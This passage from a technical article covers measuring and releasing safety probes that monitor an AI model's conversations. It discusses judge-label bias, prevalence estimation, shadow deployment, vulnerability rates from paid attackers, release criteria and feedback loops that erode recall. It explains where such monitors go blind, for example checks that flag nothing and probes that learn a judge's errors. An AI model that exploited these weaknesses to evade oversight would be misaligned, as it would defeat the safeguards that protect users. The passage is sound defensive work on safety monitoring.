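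A probe trained on the judge's labels is especially likely to cause this problem, because it tends to raise false alarms on the same exchanges as the judge. Suppose that the old and new probes each flag 45 harmful and 500 benign exchanges, and that the judge mislabels as harmful 14% of the old probe's false alarms but 60% of the new one's. If the developer uses the 14% rate to correct both counts, the new probe appears to have caught about 342 harmful exchanges instead of 45.

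### Estimating prevalence from the judge's labels

To turn error rates into expected numbers of missed attacks and false alarms, the developer also needs the prevalence. Let r be the share of traffic that the judge marks as harmful, t its recall, b its false positive rate and π the prevalence. The judge's positives are either correct or false, so r = tπ + b(1 − π), and therefore

π = (r − b)/(t − b).

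Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. In the running example, r is 0.346% and t is 91.4%. Lowering the assumed b from 0.30% to 0.25% doubles the estimate from 0.05% to about 0.10%. The corrected loss is just as sensitive to b.

The developer has to measure b and t on exchanges that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as approximately

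[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − π)² b(1 − b)/m₀ + π² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − b)²

where n is the number of exchanges that only the judge has labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of benign and harmful exchanges used to measure its errors. With n = 100,000, m₀ = 10,000 and m₁ = 200, the standard error is 0.063 percentage points. The 95% interval for the prevalence then runs from zero to about 0.17%. Uncertainty about b accounts for about 90% of the variance, and uncertainty about t for almost none. To minimise the variance, Lee and colleagues' rule would use about 54 benign exchanges for every harmful one.

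Reviewers who read 10,000 random exchanges could instead count the harmful ones. They would find five on average, and the standard error would be 0.022 points, about a third as large as with the correction. The correction is therefore a poor use of human labels when harm is much rarer than the judge's false positives. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit in a much easier setting, Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested there would have given a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

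The correction is more useful for tracking changes in prevalence over time. If the judge's error rates stay constant, the change between two months is the change in r divided by t − b. Because b is much smaller than t, an error of 0.05 points in b no longer matters.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many judge labels with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any machine-learning system that can predict a quantity too expensive to measure everywhere. People label a random sample of L exchanges, and the judge labels these and U others. In the form given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimated prevalence is

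λ × (judge's average on the U exchanges) + average of (human label − λ × judge's label) on the L exchanges

where a label is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. The second part corrects the judge's bias, so for any fixed λ the estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor. With λ = 0, the developer ignores the judge. With λ = 1, it takes the judge's rate and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels.

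Suppose people label 10,000 random exchanges and find five harmful ones, while the judge marks 35 of the same exchanges as harmful and 0.346% of another 90,000. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.346% + (5 − 35)/10,000, or about 0.05%. Its standard error is 0.058 percentage points, compared with 0.022 from human labels alone, because the judge's many false positives add noise. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) shows how to choose λ automatically. Here the best value is about 0.12, which lowers the variance by 11% compared with human labels alone.

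The gain is much larger for common kinds of harm. If 3% of exchanges were harassment and the judge had the same error rates, a well-chosen λ and a very large number of judge labels would make each human label as informative as five to six human labels used without the judge.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives a biased estimate unless the sample that people label has the same share of harmful exchanges as the traffic. They also show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the shares differ, if the judge's error rates are the same in both. A developer that deliberately included more suspicious exchanges in the sample has to reweight it before using prediction-powered inference.

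### Shadow deployment

Shadow deployment lets the developer measure the new probe's flag rate on live traffic and find software faults without interrupting anyone. It cannot show how people would react to being blocked. Attackers don't adapt to a probe that never blocks them, and users whose harmless requests are flagged don't rephrase them and try again.

Cunningham and colleagues ran a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. An earlier Anthropic system had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

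A low flag rate shows that the system would rarely interrupt users, but it isn't evidence of recall, since a broken probe that flags nothing has a rate of 0%. In the running example, a rate of 0.05% means 50 flagged exchanges. Those could be all 50 harmful exchanges or 50 harmless ones, so recall could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore also counted the serious vulnerabilities that their paid attackers found in each system.

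| System | Traffic flagged | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The system with the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt had the second-highest flag rate. These results are uncertain, because the attackers found only one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the final system. If the final system were as vulnerable as the system in the first row, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time.

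Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an extreme case of a low flag rate. Their company's software takes food and drink orders in conversation and has an automatic check meant to catch faulty conversations. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. In a larger set of 220, a language-model judge noted a suspected fault in 125, but the check again flagged none. The software never passed the judge's quality scores to the check, which responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. No prevalence correction can recover the true rate from such a system. A developer should therefore send known attacks through the complete system during shadow deployment and confirm that each stage responds as intended.

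### Release criteria and rollback

Neither Kramár and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues state what a new probe must achieve before release. A developer could start with conditions like these and set the exact limits before running the tests.

| Test | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Later traffic from new users | The false positive rate is below a fixed limit, including for long conversations and each major language |
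| 2,000 fixed curated attacks | The developer can rule out a loss of more than one percentage point of recall |
| Hard negatives | The new probe flags no more than the old one |
| Disagreements on live traffic | People have examined every harmful exchange that only the old probe caught |
| Known attacks sent through the complete system | Each one leads to the intended action |

The condition for curated attacks is achievable. If the two probes disagree on 80 of the 2,000 attacks, 40 in each direction, the 95% margin of error for the difference in recall is about 0.9 percentage points. Results for individual kinds of attack are much less certain, because each of the 40 kinds has only 50 attacks. Recall will appear to fall on a few kinds by chance, so the developer should retest those kinds with new attacks before rejecting the probe.

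A probe that meets the conditions can first act on a small share of accounts. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and the probe acts on 1% of them. At a flag rate of 0.05%, it flags about five a day, and the developer couldn't reliably tell within a day if the rate had doubled. At 10% of traffic, a doubling would raise the daily count from about 50 to 100, which is easy to notice.

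To make rollback quick, the developer should store the old weights, threshold and preprocessing code together, and run the old probe in shadow deployment for a few weeks. A sudden rise in the flag rate or in complaints would be a reason to switch back. A loss of recall is harder to notice, so the developer should keep sending known attacks through the live system. If the language model changes along with the probe, the developer also has to restore the old model, or map the old probe to the new model in advance.

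### Feedback loops over repeated cycles

Each probe influences the data that will train the next one. If a probe blocks a certain kind of attack, attackers stop trying it, and the attack disappears from recent traffic. A developer that gives too much weight to recent traffic may then train a probe that no longer recognises the attack.

If each monthly retraining lowers recall by one point, every new probe might pass a comparison with its predecessor, but recall would be 12 points lower after a year. The developer should therefore compare each new probe with the first one released as well as the latest. If the language model has changed since the first release, the developer can compare the two probes' recorded results on the fixed attacks.

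Another warning sign is that the probe's agreement with the judge rises while its agreement with human reviewers stays flat or falls. The probe is then probably learning more of the judge's mistakes. This can get worse if the developer uses the probe's scores to choose which exchanges to label and then fine-tunes the judge on those labels.

The fixed test set also becomes less informative with use. If developers write training examples to correct its failures after every cycle, recall on the set will rise even if recall on other attacks doesn't. Developers can keep part of the set hidden from the people who build the training data, and add newly discovered attacks as a separate group so that new results can still be compared with old ones.

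A control probe can help separate these effects from changes in the traffic. In each cycle, the developer trains a second probe on curated data and human labels, without any labels from the judge. If the main probe increasingly flags benign exchanges that the control doesn't, the judge's labels are a likely cause. If both probes get worse on the same recent exchanges, users have probably changed what they ask, and the developer needs new examples.
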